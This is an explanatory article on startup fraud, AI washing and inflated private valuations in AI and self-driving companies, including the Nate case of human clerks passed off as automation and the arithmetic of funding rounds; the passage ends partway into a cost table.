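# Fraud and unsupported valuations among AI and self-driving startups, and how to tell substance from hype

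## The difference between fraud, exaggeration and a high price

Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into artificial intelligence (AI) and self-driving vehicles, much of it into startups. Some of these startups raised money on technology, test results, customers or revenue that did not exist. Others stated nothing false but sold shares at prices far higher than anything they had shown would support. People call all of this "hype", but the word covers three different things: a false statement of fact made to get money, a vague or optimistic claim, and an honest bet on the future.

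### One startup, three ways of raising money

Suppose a startup sells software that reads invoices. According to its logs, the software finishes 10 of every 100 invoices and clerks in another country finish the rest. The founder has these logs but tells a prospective investor that the software finishes 95 of every 100 by itself. Anyone with access to the logs can prove that statement false.

If the founder instead says only that the company is "reinventing the back office with intelligent automation", nobody could use its logs to disprove the claim. US courts call such talk puffery, meaning praise too vague to treat as a statement of fact.

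Or the founder shows an investor the logs, admits to 10 in 100, and predicts 95 within three years. The investor buys anyway, at a price that makes sense only if the prediction comes true, and may lose everything even though nobody has lied.

Under US securities law, a false statement is fraud only if it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision, and the speaker acted with scienter, that is, an intent to deceive or recklessness close to it.

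Andrew Ng, founder of the AI company Landing AI, made a similar distinction in an interview for Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019). Ng said that many AI systems need a lot of human help at first, and that trouble comes when people underestimate how hard it is to automate further, or when someone misrepresents the degree of automation "at a given moment". Underestimating the difficulty is a forecasting error, whereas misrepresenting the current degree of automation is a false statement about the present.

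Real cases are less clear-cut than the invoice startup. A founder who hides the current figure of 10 and promises 95 by next spring has made a forecast, but it misleads the listener about what the software can do now. A true statement can also mislead by omission. For example, a founder might say the software finishes 95 in 100 of the invoices it is given, without mentioning that clerks have already picked out the easy ones. Nisli, writing on startup fraud in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, finds the line between marketing and material misstatement clear when a claim is specific and numerical, but unclear when a company exaggerates something real.

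Safe Superintelligence, the AI laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded, is an example of a risky investment whose main risk was disclosed. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in the company, which *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) called "a lab with no product". The laboratory said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. By late August it had raised $7 billion in total and might soon have something to unveil, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026). Its backers may be badly wrong about what it will build, but they bought when the lack of a product was public knowledge. Neither a high price nor a later collapse is in itself evidence of fraud.

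### Who takes part, and what each of them can see

The founder and a few engineers know what the product does. Everyone else sees a part of it.

Angel investors, wealthy people who invest their own money, often invest first, and venture capital funds follow with larger sums. A venture fund collects commitments from its own investors, buys shares in fast-growing companies, and tries to sell them within its life of about ten years, either when the company lists on a stock exchange or when a bigger company buys it. Venture funds put $215 billion into 14,320 deals in 2024, according to the *Staff Report* on small-business finance for fiscal year 2025 from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares. Before investing, investors do their own checks on the company, called due diligence, and decide for themselves how thorough to be.

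Lenders usually get involved once a startup has revenue to lend against, so a founder who inflates sales may deceive a bank as well as the shareholders. Auditors compare the books with bank records and contracts, but they do not test whether the software works. Customers know whether they got what they paid for but seldom know how it was done. For example, a shopper whose parcel arrives cannot tell whether a program or a clerk placed the order.

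The SEC can bring civil cases, the Department of Justice can bring criminal ones, and each state has its own securities regulator. Vehicle companies also answer to road-safety agencies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, issues the permits for testing driverless cars there. It decides whether a car may use the road but doesn't regulate what the company tells its shareholders.

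### Raising hundreds of millions without prior review

A company that sells shares in the United States must either register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Companies register to hold an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. The company files a long disclosure document and may not sell until the registration takes effect. Startups rely on exemptions, mainly Rule 506(b), part of a group of rules called Regulation D.

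According to the SEC's *Private Placements* (2024), a company may raise an unlimited amount from any number of "accredited" investors, plus up to 35 others who know enough about finance to judge the risk, as long as it does not advertise the offer. It does not have to give accredited investors any particular disclosure documents. Within 15 days after the first sale, it must file Form D, a short notice with basic facts about the company, its managers and the offering.

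A person qualifies as an accredited investor with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 together with a spouse), a net worth above $1 million excluding their home, or certain finance licenses. About 13% of the US population qualifies. The SEC staff's investor bulletin *Private Placements under Regulation D* explains that these buyers have less need of the protections that come with registration because they can fend for themselves or survive the loss. It also warns that regulators typically do not review the offering documents, that Form D does not amount to approval, and that buyers are "generally on their own" in getting the information they need.

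Private offerings under Rule 506(b) are common. Between July 2024 and June 2025, companies other than investment funds raised $378 billion through them and $47 billion through IPOs, according to the SEC report. Registered offerings other than IPOs raised $1.4 trillion, so public markets still supply most of the money overall. But a company that has never listed ordinarily raises its first hundreds of millions of dollars privately.

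A startup can also stay private for a long time. Under the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* rules, a company must begin publishing regular reports once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Founders, staff and a few dozen funds can own a company worth billions without reaching either shareholder threshold.

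The ban on fraud applies to both private and public sales. A founder pitching privately to investors may not misstate a material fact, or omit one that they need in order not to be misled. But private sales are not reviewed beforehand, and Nisli points out that if no investor or whistleblower comes forward, a fraud may go unnoticed for some time. The North Dakota Securities Department's *Informed Investor Advisory* attributes a greater potential for fraud to this lack of review, and adds that private placements regularly rank among the most common subjects of state enforcement. That ranking doesn't by itself show a high rate of fraud, since thousands of companies make such offerings every year and even a low rate would produce many cases.

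The pool of buyers may grow. On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding a credential such as an accountant's license, whatever their wealth.

### What a startup can misstate

False claims by AI and vehicle companies are about one or more of these: who or what does the product's work, how well it performs, who pays for it and, for vehicles, whether it drives without a person.

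A company misrepresents its product when it sells human labor, or another firm's AI model, as its own technology. The key measure is the automation rate, the share of tasks completed without human help. At Nate, a shopping app, prosecutors put that rate at "effectively zero" while its founder, Albert Saniger, claimed success rates above 90%. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the case was still in pretrial in mid-2026, according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of technology-fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

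A company can build all of its own software and still lie about how well it works, by inventing a test score, quoting an accuracy figure with no data behind it, or staging a demonstration. The best-known precedent is Theranos, a blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million on an analyzer that, the SEC alleged, could run only a limited number of tests. In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

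Claims about who pays cover customers, contracts and revenue. Startups often quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is subscription income at one moment scaled up to a year, so a single good month can produce an impressive figure. SEC staff give the much cruder example of a broker, Advanced Equities, that allegedly told buyers a private energy company had more than $2 billion in orders, though the backlog never exceeded $42 million.

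A self-driving company can mislead people about how much its cars rely on humans. Engineers use a scale from the standards body SAE International, on which a Level 4 car needs no human driver within stated places and conditions. A company can claim Level 4 while an employee behind the wheel keeps taking over. It can also fail to disclose remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or direct a driverless car when its software cannot decide what to do. Using remote assistance is compatible with Level 4 and is not dishonest, but concealing how much the cars depend on it is.

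A company can be truthful about one of these facts and false about another. Builder.ai, which sold app development, delivered working apps to paying customers but reported sales that it later had to cut steeply. Prosecutors accuse Nate's founder of lying about the software, not the accounts. Testing Builder.ai's apps would not have revealed the problem with its sales figures, and checking Nate's bank statements might not have revealed the alleged lies about its software.

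### Where the term "AI washing" comes from

"AI washing" means falsely claiming that a product or company uses AI, or exaggerating how well it does. The phrase copies "greenwashing", the older term for exaggerating environmental friendliness. The term was in use by July 2017, when the research firm Gartner (2017) complained that software vendors were applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately". Gartner counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI companies or said they used AI. It was concerned about confusion among buyers, not fraud.

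Two years later the phrase had come to mean something closer to deception. Frank Chen, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios that a fund now needed detective skills to distinguish real machine learning from ordinary statistics, or from "a big team in the Philippines transcribing speech manually". Axios gave the example of Engineer.ai (later renamed Builder.ai), which had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design and was secretly using human developers overseas.

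Regulators then began using the phrase. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Its chair, Gary Gensler, called the conduct AI washing. The firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

AI washing is therefore a much wider category than fraud. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) includes both a service that relies on human workers but advertises itself as fully autonomous and a product that its maker calls "smart" or "intelligent" without technical detail. The first could be a false statement of fact, while the second is probably puffery. Another of the paper's examples, a workflow of fixed rules sold as "AI-powered", is harder to place. The paper classes it as a fictitious claim, but the usual definition of AI is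 loose enough to include the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which were large sets of rules written by people, so a seller could defend the label as literally true. Prosecutors charge people with securities fraud or wire fraud, and they have to prove a particular falsehood whatever the press calls it.

### Why Tesla and Cruise belong in the account

Neither Tesla nor Cruise is an ordinary startup. Tesla is a listed carmaker with audited accounts and millions of cars on the road, so its customers are clearly real. But part of its share price has long depended on investors expecting driverless cars, and for years it sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" that required drivers to keep watching the road. Critics, including regulators and some buyers, have called the name misleading, which Tesla disputes.

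Cruise was a startup until General Motors bought it in 2016. As a GM subsidiary, it raised billions of dollars from outside investors, and it did run cars with nobody inside on the streets of San Francisco. It got into trouble for what it told the authorities after one of those cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

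Tesla and Cruise operated far more publicly than a private startup does. Tesla's promises and their dates are on the public record, and Cruise had to report crashes and hold permits, so outsiders could compare claims with events in a way that Nate's investors could not. Both companies also influenced how much investors would pay for smaller self-driving companies, which raised money on the prospect of reaching the same market.

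## How a startup gets a high valuation before it has proved anything

A private startup gets its price from one negotiation every year or two between a founder and an investor who already wants to buy, whereas thousands of people trade a listed company's shares every day, some of them betting that the price will fall. The press then reports the startup's negotiated price as what the company is worth.

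### A funding round, step by step

Startups raise money in rounds, starting with a small seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. The founder works out how much cash the company needs and pitches to several funds. One of them, the lead investor, offers a term sheet, a short document that sets the amount, the price per share and the rights that come with the shares. The fund does its due diligence while lawyers draft the contracts. The company then creates a new class of shares and sells them to the lead investor and anyone else joining the round.

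Suppose a startup has 90 million shares and sells 10 million new ones at $10 each. It raises $100 million, and the new investors own 10% of the company. Multiplying the $10 price by all 100 million shares gives the post-money valuation, $1 billion. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, $900 million. Investors call a private company valued above $1 billion a "unicorn", so this one is at the threshold, although the new investors paid only $100 million and nobody has offered $1 billion for the whole company.

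A startup's valuation at the seed stage depends little on any measurement of the business. *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026) covers more than 1,000 recent rounds on Carta, a company that keeps shareholder records for startups, and reports that seed investors bought a median of 18% of the company. A founder who needs $4.5 million and sells 18% gets a valuation of $25 million, which is also the median for seed-stage AI startups. If the founder needs twice as much and investors still want 18%, the valuation doubles, though nothing else about the company has changed.

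The most optimistic bidder also tends to set the price. If nine funds think a startup is worth $300 million and a tenth thinks $1 billion, the founder takes the tenth fund's money. If the company were listed, the other nine could bet on a fall by selling its shares short. Because it is private, they can only decline to invest, so the headline price doesn't reflect their lower estimates.

### What the new investor gets besides a percentage

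Founders and staff usually own ordinary shares (common stock in the US), while new investors usually get convertible preferred shares. When the company is sold, preferred shareholders can either take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the proceeds.

Suppose a larger company buys the startup in the example for $300 million. Converting would give the new investor 10%, or $30 million, so the investor asks for repayment instead and gets the full $100 million. That leaves $200 million for the other 90 million shares. Someone who owns 10 million of them, also 10% of the company, gets about $22 million. At the headline price, both holdings had appeared to be worth $100 million.

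If the company sells for more than $1 billion, the new investor receives 10% of the sale price and makes a profit. If it sells for between $100 million and $1 billion, the investor gets its $100 million back. If it sells for less than $100 million, the investor receives the entire sale price but still takes a loss.

A fund that privately thinks a startup is worth $750 million may still invest at a $1 billion valuation if it gets repaid first. The founder gets a number that helps with hiring and publicity, and the fund accepts a smaller profit if the company succeeds in exchange for some protection if it disappoints. Neither has lied to the other, but the protection is only a first claim on whatever the company can sell, so the fund may recover nothing if the technology never existed.

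Investors can also lose the protection of preferred shares when a company goes public, because those shares typically convert automatically to common shares in a large enough IPO. Some investors therefore negotiate a veto over low-priced IPOs, or a "ratchet" that gives them extra shares if the IPO price falls below an agreed level.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2017), finance professors Will Gornall of the University of British Columbia and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford estimate how much these terms inflate valuations. They start with a company much like the one above, which raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation after earlier raising $50 million. New and old investors have equal rights to repayment. They estimate that the company is worth $771 million, so the post-money valuation is 30% too high. They then change one term at a time.

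| Change to the standard deal | Headline value exceeds fair value by |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| New investor gets repaid before earlier investors | 36% |
| New investor gets 1.25 times the money back | 42% |
| New investor gets the money back and also a full share of the rest | 53% |
| Ratchet guarantees the money back in an IPO | 56% |
| Ratchet guarantees a 25% profit in an IPO | 75% |
| New investor gets twice the money back | 94% |

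Part of the 30% overstatement is unrelated to investor protection, because the post-money formula also counts unissued shares set aside for future employees. Leaving those shares out of the standard deal cuts the overstatement to 23%.

The payments company Square, for example, sold 9.7 million shares at $15.46 each in October 2014, and multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev put the fair value at $2.2 billion, because the new investors had priority over everyone else and a ratchet guaranteeing them a 20% profit in an IPO. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the IPO. The 2014 investors received $93 million in extra shares under the ratchet.

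A startup's headline valuation can rise while the company loses value. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its post-money valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67%. They add that such terms are not necessarily manipulation and may just reflect how hard it was to raise money.

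### How far unicorn prices exceed fair value

Gornall and Strebulaev then applied the method to American unicorns. They found 156 that met their criteria, dropped 21 for lack of documents or key details, and kept 135. For each company, lawyers and law students read the certificate of incorporation, the legal filing that lists every class of shares and its rights. The average company had eight classes of shares.

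The model assumes that a company's value changes randomly, with a volatility of 90% a year, and that the company is sold, goes public or fails after four years on average. It calculates what each class of shares would receive in every possible outcome. The fair value is the present value of the whole company at which the newest shares are worth exactly what their buyers paid.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) studied 135 startups valued at $1 billion or more and found that their post-money valuations averaged 48% above fair value. Fourteen were more than 100% above it. Ordinary shares, which lack the protections attached to investors' preferred shares, were overvalued by 56% on average. Once the model accounted for those protections, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

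The 48% covers only the error of pricing every other share as if it had the same rights as the newest ones. The model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price, so if they overpaid because of hype or a founder's lies, the "fair value" is too high as well. The sample also ends in March 2017, well before the current AI boom, and today's AI companies may not offer the same mix of terms. The choice of volatility has little effect, since the overstatement in the standard deal stays between 26% and 31% for volatilities from 50% to 130% a year.

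The method's main requirement is a fair price for at least one class of shares, which analysts often take from a round in which informed, independent investors bought (Strebulaev and Vasconcelos, *Challenges in the Valuation of VC-Backed Companies*, 2022). Morningstar's *What Are Unicorns Worth* describes another approach, which estimates prices between rounds. In a test on deals from early 2021 to early 2023, it correctly identified 78% of the rounds in which a valuation rose or fell by at least 5%. Morningstar recommends it more for baskets of companies than for single ones.

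According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, outsiders valuing a private AI company must rely on funding terms, press reports, customer contracts, prices in private resales of its shares, and whatever annualized revenue the company discloses, a figure that a founder can inflate.

### The case for paying a high price

Venture investors have a serious argument for prices that look absurd next to current sales. Most startups fail and a few become enormous, so a startup's value today depends mostly on its small chance of becoming enormous. A 3% chance of a company worth $50 billion is worth $1.5 billion. By that arithmetic, a startup with no revenue is a bargain at $1 billion, even though it has a 97% chance of falling short of $50 billion.

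The $1.5 billion is too high for two reasons. Later rounds will create new shares, shrinking existing owners' percentages (dilution), and money in the future is worth less than money now (discounting). Suppose the $50 billion arrives after seven years and three more rounds, each selling 18% of the company. Today's shares would then make up 55% of the total. At a required return of 10% a year, a dollar in seven years is worth 51 cents now. A 3% chance of the $50 billion is therefore worth about $420 million to today's shareholders, and an investor buying at a $1 billion valuation would have to believe the chance is about 7%.

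Some startups do reach valuations far above $50 billion. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) lists Anthropic's announcements of post-money valuations of $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026. Allowing for the new shares sold in the two later rounds, the share price rose roughly four and a half times in under nine months. By late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A fund that refused every company without profits would have missed both. But people remember these companies because they succeeded. Investors in self-driving cars made the same kind of bet, and several later wrote off most of the money.

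The weak point in this valuation is the 3% estimate. If the true chance is 1%, the startup is worth $500 million before the corrections, a third as much, and nobody can tell which chance is right by looking at the company. Track records don't help much either. A fund that makes 30 independent bets has a 40% chance of ending up without a single winner if each bet has a 3% chance of success, and a 74% chance if each has a 1% chance. So even after ten years without a winner, neither the fund nor its investors can tell which estimate was right.

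This also shows why a false claim can be worth so much to a founder. If an invented test result raises an investor's estimate of the company's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the price triples, even though the investor still expects the company to fail.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* recommends building a valuation from several scenarios, including one in which AI becomes a cheap commodity, instead of setting a single target price. The investor then has to write down the probability of each scenario, so others can argue with it, though this doesn't make the probabilities any more certain.

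### How much the AI label adds

In 2019 the London venture firm MMC Ventures reviewed the products, websites and documents of 2,830 European companies regarded as AI startups. It found no evidence of AI in 40% of cases, according to TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019). These companies had not necessarily lied, since others may have assumed they used AI. MMC's David Kelnar spoke of companies that "people assume and think are AI companies". The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because any software company can quickly add a language model to its product.

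*State of Private Markets* (Walker, 2026) reports that in 2025 the median AI valuation on Carta was 38% above the median for other startups at Series A, and 193% above it at Series E and later. These figures don't show whether the AI label itself raises valuations.

But these are simple comparisons of medians, and AI companies may really be growing faster. They also need more cash for computing power, and raising more pushes up the valuation when investors insist on their usual percentage. The pattern across stages fits these explanations better than it fits the idea that the AI label alone raises valuations. The label should matter most at the seed stage, when investors have little else to go on, but the gap looks small there. Dowd (2026), in *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*, puts the median seed valuation for all startups at $24 million in the last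 quarter of 2025, compared with $25 million for AI startups in the months around it. The first figure includes AI companies, so the true gap is somewhat larger. Walker, in *AI Is the Clear Outlier at the Seed Stage Right Now*, found that only AI infrastructure startups, which include the builders of new models, had seed valuations far above the rest, and told other founders to ignore the headline valuations.

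*Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (Sudarmaji, 2026) found no funding premium for AI startups. The last rounds of 1,156 AI startups averaged $115 million, against $118 million for 1,694 others, a difference well within chance. I give this result very little weight. The data come from a public file on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and the file has nearly the same number of companies at every stage from pre-seed to IPO, whereas the number of real startups falls sharply at each stage. The paper's table of stages also adds up to 924 AI companies, not 1,156, and the paper measures money raised, not valuation.

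EIX, a website that presents research on entrepreneurship, describes a study in which low to moderate hype went with higher valuations, but beyond a tipping point, more hype went with lower ones. Under some conditions, such as when a startup made strong claims about its identity, even extreme hype helped. These results are hard to reconcile with Nisli's claim that the more a startup exaggerates, the higher its valuation climbs. Investors seem to discount some hype, at least when it becomes obvious.

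There is good evidence that startups get an AI premium, but little that the word "AI" alone produces it. A convincing test would compare companies with similar growth, staffing and cash needs that differ only in whether they call themselves AI companies.

### Laboratories with billions and no product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a clear example of a startup that got a high valuation without a product. Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded the laboratory in June 2024. That September it raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, with no revenue and no published research, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In July 2026, 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer, so the 2025 valuation equals nearly $1 billion for each of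 them.

The $32 billion valuation of Sutskever's startup is less strange than it sounds if investors are betting on a small chance of a very large success. If success means a company the size of Anthropic, at $965 billion, the valuation implies about a 3% chance, before accounting for dilution and discounting. Investors were judging Sutskever's record, which includes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, and years as OpenAI's chief scientist.

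Nvidia, by its own account, at least got close access to SSI's confidential research before agreeing to invest this summer. Press reports put its investment at $5 billion. But Nvidia also makes the chips that SSI will use, so it can profit from SSI's growth even if the shares disappoint. That makes it a poor example of the independent buyer whose price Strebulaev and Vasconcelos treat as fair. In late August a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's backers, said he had access to what he claimed would be the year's most important model, but he didn't name its maker. Observers guessed that it was SSI's first model, though this was still a rumor at that point.

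Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in a 2025 seed round at a valuation of more than $10 billion, before it had released a model. Its first, Inkling, came out in July 2026. According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), the lab admits that Inkling is not the best model available and offers it to companies that want to adapt a model to their own needs.

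By September the lab was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more before the new money, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina's (2026) *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* summarizes other reporting that put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion, half of it from Nvidia. On November 5 the company opened a $5 billion round at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, after talks at $50 billion had collapsed, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically generated news item. If the round closes on those terms, the company will be valued at $45 billion including the new money. A third of the team has left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. The departures are a bad sign because the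 company's first valuation rested on who worked there.

A third laboratory, Flapping Airplanes, is younger still. According to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), it started in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power, and in October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation.

The first big rounds at SSI and Thinking Machines and the Flapping Airplanes round all look like larger versions of the seed round described earlier. If the reported valuations are post-money, investors bought 20% of SSI in 2024, a little under 20% of Thinking Machines and 17% of Flapping Airplanes. The founders needed a billion dollars or two for computing, the investors wanted their usual percentage, and dividing the amount raised by that percentage gave the valuation.

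### Why fund managers mark up and hurry

Venture funds typically charge their investors about 2% of the committed money each year, plus 20% of any profits. The profits take up to ten years to arrive, but the managers want to raise another fund long before that, when all they can show is the estimated value of companies they haven't yet sold.

Suppose a fund paid $20 million for its shares in the example startup and owns 10% after the round that values the company at $1 billion. The fund can report a holding worth $100 million, a fivefold gain, without having received any cash. If the company then sells for $300 million, the fund gets about $22 million.

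Several large investors in venture funds told Gornall and Strebulaev that many funds mark their holdings up to the price of the latest round. Mutual funds, which hold ordinary people's savings, do it too. After one round at the betting company DraftKings, John Hancock listed its newest preferred shares and its common shares at the same price, although Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the preferred were worth 35% more. *Fake Unicorns*, a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, accuses private equity firms of inflating values when they are raising new funds, and venture firms of telling "much bigger whoppers". Marking to the last round is well documented, but that alone does not prove an intent to mislead, since the last round is often the only price available.

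Many startup employees make the same mistake with their own pay. They value a stock option by subtracting its exercise price (what they must pay for the share) from the share price in the latest funding round. For Square options with an exercise price of $9.11, this method gave $6.34 each, while the model gave $2.85.

Investors also hurry because they fear missing a winner. A fund can lose only what it puts into a startup, but a winner it turned away might have returned a hundred times that. When several funds want the same round, the one that asks for a month to test the software may lose the deal to one that doesn't, so some investors test less before investing. Dimitri Masin, who runs the AI company Gradient Labs, wrote in *VCs are growing wary of 'AI-washing'* (2025) that fear of missing out had led investors to back almost any startup that mentioned AI in its pitch. Masin thinks investors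 have since become more careful, though his own company may benefit if they are wary of its rivals.

Investors know that founders exaggerate. In *Startup 'AI washing' alarm* (2025), an article in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, investors guessed that about three in ten startups overstate their AI, and some guessed 60–70%. A fund that believes these guesses can test every product, but it is much quicker to pay a little less for every stake and rely on its right to be repaid first.

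## Human workers or another firm's model sold as the company's own AI

A customer taps a button in an app, and the request goes to a clerk, who does the job by hand and marks it finished. The customer gets the same confirmation that software would have produced, and an investor who tries the app sees nothing more.

A company can also license another firm's model, put its own name on the product and tell investors that it built the technology.

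### Why founders use hidden workers, and when it is honest

Clerks give a startup a product that works on its first day. The founder can sign up customers and learn what they want before the engineers have finished anything. Each job also leaves a record of what the clerk saw and did, which engineers can use to train software to take over. Many founders who start this way expect the clerks to be temporary. Even the prosecutors of Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, accept that he wanted to automate purchases. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app* (Combs, 2025) quotes their indictment, which describes automation as "always the goal" but "never the reality".

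The arrangement is honest if investors know about the clerks, pay a price that accounts for their wages, and can see the clerks' share of the work falling over time. If clerks handle 38% of a company's orders this year and 20% next year, the company is automating, provided it hasn't stopped accepting difficult orders. If the share stays at 38%, the company is an outsourcing business with good software. Such a business can make money, but investors shouldn't value it as if its labor costs were about to disappear.

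It can be hard to tell from outside whether workers are doing a product's job or helping to improve the product. In 2024 The Information reported that Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, which let customers leave without checking out, depended on thousands of contract workers in India who routinely had to step in. Amazon disputed this and said the workers mainly labeled video to improve the system.

### Nate

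Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to give shoppers one checkout for every online store. A customer who found a pair of sneakers would tap "buy", and the app would choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. The Information reported that Nate charged $1 per transaction.

Most public information about how Nate operated comes from an indictment and a parallel SEC complaint, both from April 2025. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the claims about what he knew and hid are allegations.

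The SEC (2025) alleges in its complaint that Saniger misled investors from the first fundraising round. He told one venture fund that neural networks processed orders in 10 seconds on average. He gave another fund a pitch deck that described Nate as "the first non-human executive assistant". An employee of the second fund bought something through the app, and the purchase appeared to go through as promised. According to the SEC, contractors were placing virtually all orders by hand at the time.

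The same employee asked Saniger for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied by email on or about February 28, 2020. He wrote that, excluding problems such as declined cards and sold-out goods, the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time if Nate's users represented the whole world. On the sites its actual customers used most, he wrote, it succeeded more than 99% of the time. Within five weeks, each fund had invested $4 million.

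The wording of that email could matter at a trial. The employee asked how often people stepped in, and Saniger answered with a "success" rate that depended on an imagined population of users. The SEC argues that his answer implied most purchases needed no human. A defense lawyer could argue that the rate was a hypothetical estimate, but that defense would be weaker for the pitch deck, which promised a digital assistant that could shop "without human intervention".

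Nate opened to the public in July 2020 and sold about $34 million of shares in its Series A round, which closed in June 2021. The new pitch deck claimed that Nate's neural networks "understand HTML", the code web pages are written in, and shop the way consumers do. On June 11, 2021, an employee on the automation team confirmed to Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

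According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the US Department of Justice's summary of the indictment, hundreds of "purchasing assistants" at a call center in the Philippines completed the orders. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Nate tracked its automation rate on an internal dashboard. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard, told employees to keep the rate secret and sometimes justified this by calling the data a "trade secret". The SEC adds that he ordered the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other staff, so most of Nate's employees didn't know how little the software could do.

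Saniger also allegedly tried to hide the clerks from investors. He had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. He told the contractors to remove any mention of Nate from their social media, according to Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault in *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*.

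CBS News reports that Nate set up a new call center in Romania after a deadly tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021. Combs writes that the storm caused a backlog of purchases, which made the deception unravel. The SEC's timeline suggests a later cause, because Nate kept looking for new investors until a news report appeared eight months after the storm.

That same autumn, as the holiday shopping season approached, Saniger told his engineers to build bots, programs that can shop only on the websites engineers have prepared them for. He had earlier dismissed competitors' products as "dumb bots", and Nate's first pitch deck said that bots crash whenever a merchant adds a product or changes its design. DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025) explains that the distinction mattered to investors because Nate had presented bots as costly and easy for stores to detect,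 and AI as the reason it could grow and make a profit. A universal shopping app is much more expensive to build if each new store needs its own engineering work.

In June 2022 The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that workers in the Philippines had entered customers' details by hand for a significant portion of Nate's 2021 transactions. Some orders went in hours after the customer tapped the button. The Verge (2022) later gave the reported range as 60% to 100% of checkouts, which is consistent with the government's account that people did nearly everything until Nate began using bots late in the year. The evidence for the central fact of the case, that people entered the orders, doesn't come only from prosecutors, since reporters had learned it from their own sources almost three years before the charges.

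After the article, Saniger allegedly maintained that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, labeling and training data, and unusual purchases the software couldn't finish. Nate failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported that Saniger entered his plea that December and that his $250,000 bond lets him live in Spain. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the court had scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026, so no jury had yet weighed the evidence.

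### Success rate and automation rate

The investor's question and Saniger's answer were about different numbers. The success rate is the share of orders that customers receive correctly, whoever does the work. The automation rate is the share completed without any human involvement.

Suppose an app receives 1,000 orders. Software completes 620 without any human action. Clerks work on the other 380, completing 350 and giving up on 30. The app's success rate is 97% and its automation rate is 62%.

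The 97% is the chance that a customer's sneakers arrive, but an investor also needs the 62%, because it determines what the orders cost. If the software costs 5 cents for each order it receives, and a clerk spends six minutes on each order he or she handles and costs $10 an hour with supervision, then each order that reaches a clerk costs an extra dollar. For the 1,000 orders, the company pays $50 for software and $380 for clerks, or 44 cents for each of the 970 completed orders.

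The table compares this company with two others that also complete 97% of orders. Each charges Nate's $1 fee per completed order, but the costs are invented. The last column uses 10,000 orders a day, the volume Saniger told investors Nate could handle, according to CBS News.

| Automation rate | Orders that reach a clerk, out of 1,000 | Cost per completed order | Profit per completed order | Eight-hour shifts a day at 10,000 orders |
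|---|---|---|---|---|
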